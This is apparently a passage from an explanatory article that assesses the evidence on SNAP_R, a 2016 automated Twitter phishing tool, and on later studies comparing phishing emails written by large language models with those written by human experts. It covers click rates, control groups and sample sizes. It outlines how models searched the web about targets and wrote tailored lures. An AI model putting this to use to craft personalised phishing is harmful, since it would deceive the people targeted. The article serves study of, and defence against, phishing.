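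According to the 2018 paper, Seymour and Tully compared their results "with controlled experiments and statistics from previous literature". The phrase may refer only to earlier work, such as that of Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, and not to controlled experiments they ran themselves. Neither SNAP_R test had a control group, so neither was a controlled experiment in the usual sense.

Seymour and Tully also use the word "controlled" for the contest, which they ran "in a controlled environment without post scheduling". Here it means only that they switched off the scheduling, which made throughput easier to measure but does not help explain the click rate. Fox-Brewster, the human competitor, could not serve as a control group either, because he picked his own hashtags and wrote his own messages.

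### A fair test

A fair test would start by fixing a single audience, such as the eligible users of one hashtag, before anyone writes a message. The researchers would then randomly assign each user to receive a generic tweet, a tweet tailored to them by a person or a tweet tailored to them by the program. Random assignment makes the groups differ only by chance, even in unmeasured traits. Every tweet would come from the same kind of account, carry the same kind of link and follow the same timing rule. The researchers would also decide in advance which visits to count as human.

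Comparing the machine group's click rate with the human group's would show which writer did better, and comparing it with the generic group's would show the benefit of the program's tailored text over a stock message. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers could add a fourth group whose members each get a tweet that SNAP_R wrote for somebody else. The English would be just as clumsy, but the subject would be wrong, so any drop in clicks from the machine group's rate would be due to the missing personalisation.

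Such a test needs more people than the 90-message trial had. It needs about 290 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 20% to 30%. SNAP_R reached 819 people in the contest, so Seymour and Tully could have compared generic tweets with tailored ones in less than two hours of tweeting.

### The same message from a friend or a stranger

Researchers at Indiana University had used a control group 11 years before SNAP_R. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes their experiment, which Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz cited for its high click rate. In April 2005 the team collected data on students' friendships from social networking sites and sent students aged 18 to 24 emails that appeared to come from a friend. The control group got the same message from an invented person with a university address.

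Of the 487 students sent a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) followed the link and entered a valid university username and password. In the control group, 15 of 94 (16%) did. These are percentages of everyone who was sent a message, so the click rates must have been at least as high. Jagatic and colleagues do not explain how they divided the students, but pre-existing differences between the groups are unlikely to account for a gap of 56 percentage points.

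Because the wording was the same, the difference must come mainly from the apparent sender. The only personal information the researchers needed was a friend's name, which made the attack far more successful without any tailored prose.

In a further run, a coding error caused students to receive messages that contained someone else's name and appeared to come from the students themselves. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords, which suggests that some people pay little attention to the text. Such readers might also have overlooked SNAP_R's broken English.

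### Tailored emails from large language models

Experiments with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, come closer to testing what SNAP_R was meant to do. In the one described on Schneier on Security, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that human experts and an automated system both achieved a 54% click rate. They published the results in February 2026 but tested models from 2024.

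Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university email lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation as a reward. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and asked for each person's affiliation and field of work. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
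|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted spam about a research workshop | 12% (3 of 26) |
| Human experts | One shared offer to join a research project | 54% (13 of 24) |
| AI | Written for each person | 54% (14 of 26) |
| AI with human help | Written for each person, corrected if necessary | 56% (14 of 25) |

For the AI emails, the model GPT-4o searched the web for information about each participant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. The search found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases. In the last group, the researchers edited 48% of the emails, mostly by changing a few words. They sent all the emails between 10:30 am and 2 pm, so timing does not explain the differences, though it might with SNAP_R.

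Chance is unlikely to explain the control group's much lower rate. The tie between the AI and the experts is less certain. With about 25 people per group, the 95% interval for each 54% rate runs from roughly 35% to 72%, and the true difference could be as much as 28 points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues had planned the sample size to detect large effects, not to show that two groups were equal.

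The emails also differed in tailoring and in what they offered. The experts were the researchers themselves, and their email changed only the recipient's name, while the AI's emails could mention a person's own projects and interests. SNAP_R's contest had likewise compared a person's stock message with a machine's individual ones. The control email promoted a workshop that charged a fee, so its low rate reflects an unattractive offer as well as a lack of tailoring.

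In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake turned the rest of the message into one long link. Eight of the 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). Heiding and colleagues warn that the difference may be due to chance. But if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts would have lost without it. All the participants had volunteered to receive emails and supplied details that made them easier to find online, so the click rates may not apply to strangers.

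A much larger experiment had a different result. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. Generic emails had a click rate of 4.1% when a person wrote them and 3.7% when a model did. Emails tailored to the recipient had a click rate of 24.2% when a person tailored them and 10.0% when a model did.

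The comparison between the two kinds of tailored email is fairly well controlled. Czybik and colleagues drew 100 people at random from the employees with public information online. A researcher with experience of phishing spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, using the same invented senders as the software. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 got a click (95% interval 17% to 34%). The software's click rate was 10.0%, well below that range. The researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, while the software cost about three cents per email. However, the human result again depends on a single writer, as it did with Fox-Brewster.

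Czybik and colleagues also conclude that automated tailoring almost triples the click rate, but their comparison is less even. The software had nothing to base a tailored email on for the 3,731 employees without public information, so they received only generic emails. These employees made up most of the generic groups and clicked less than their colleagues. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who had public information, which allows a better comparison.

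| Public information about the recipient | Tailored by a model | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6%. Tailoring therefore raised the click rate, but less than doubled it. Nearly all the gain came from people with little or medium information, and the people the software had the most information about were the hardest to fool. This fits poorly with the idea that a program writes better bait when it has more information about its target.

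All the employees had been warned about the exercise and told to delete suspicious emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the institute of some of the researchers, gives this as one reason to expect higher click rates in real attacks. Another is that the software used only simple models running on local computers. However, the university had exempted the emails from its spam filter, and a real attacker would not have that help.

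### Human and machine writers given the same job

Other trials compared human and machine writers without tailoring the emails to individuals. In the best matched of these, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues gave GPT-4 and a communications professional identical instructions for three emails: a supervisor's request, an offer of solar eclipse glasses and a job offer. They then adjusted the human's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and personalisation.

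A university sent the emails to 9,129 of its employees. GPT-4's emails were as effective overall as the professional's, and significantly more effective in the eclipse scenario. The adjustments make it easier to attribute a difference to the wording, but they may have removed some of the professional's better ideas.

In 2023, IBM, which sells security services, compared an email written by ChatGPT with one written by its own specialists. It sent each to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. The specialists' email did slightly better, with a click rate of 14% compared with 11% for ChatGPT's (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). If each group had exactly 800 people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

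IBM's specialists had also done more research. They built their email around a real wellness programme at the company, while ChatGPT wrote about career advancement in general. Their work took about 16 hours, compared with five minutes for ChatGPT. Two other companies had agreed to take part but withdrew after seeing the emails, because they expected too many employees to click. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because it used an early chatbot and only one email from each side.

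The humans had a larger lead in an earlier trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). The click rate was 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote with a method for making phishing credible, 30% to 44% for GPT-4's emails, and 19% to 28% for generic ones. Heiding led both trials, and the machine tied with the humans in the later one, which suggests progress. But the click rate for the human-written emails also fell, from at least 69% to 54%, so part of the change probably came from different emails and participants.

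The same caution applies to figures from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, which are reproduced in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025). In March 2023, Hoxhunt's human experts had a success rate of 4.2% and its AI 2.9%. By March 2025 the AI led by 2.78% to 2.25%, but only because the human rate had fallen by nearly half, while the AI's had fallen slightly.

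Researchers can also vary the amount of personal detail while keeping the writer the same. *Engineered Persuasion (2026)* describes a survey that did this, with four levels of workplace information in AI-written messages. The participants knew the phishing was simulated and only said what they would do, so the survey measured how convincing the details seemed rather than how often people clicked.

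### What later results can say about SNAP_R

The later experiments bear most directly on the first claim about SNAP_R, that its click rate was far above that of mass phishing. They make it plausible that automated tailoring can beat generic messages, since it did so in both Heiding's 2026 study and Czybik's. The evidence on whether a machine can match manual spear phishing is mixed, since the two tied in the small study and humans clearly won in the large one. For the contest against a human, the low cost and short writing times support SNAP_R's advantage in throughput but don't show that its messages were more persuasive.

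Later experiments cannot validate the measurements from 2016. A large language model can research a person and write a coherent email that fits their work, which was far beyond SNAP_R. Even if every later model had beaten every human, we would not know how many of SNAP_R's 275 clicks came from people, or how many clicks it would have got with a stock tweet. Poor results for later models would not prove that SNAP_R had failed either, because it worked on Twitter, not by email. Only data from the original tests or a controlled trial of SNAP_R could show what its text contributed.
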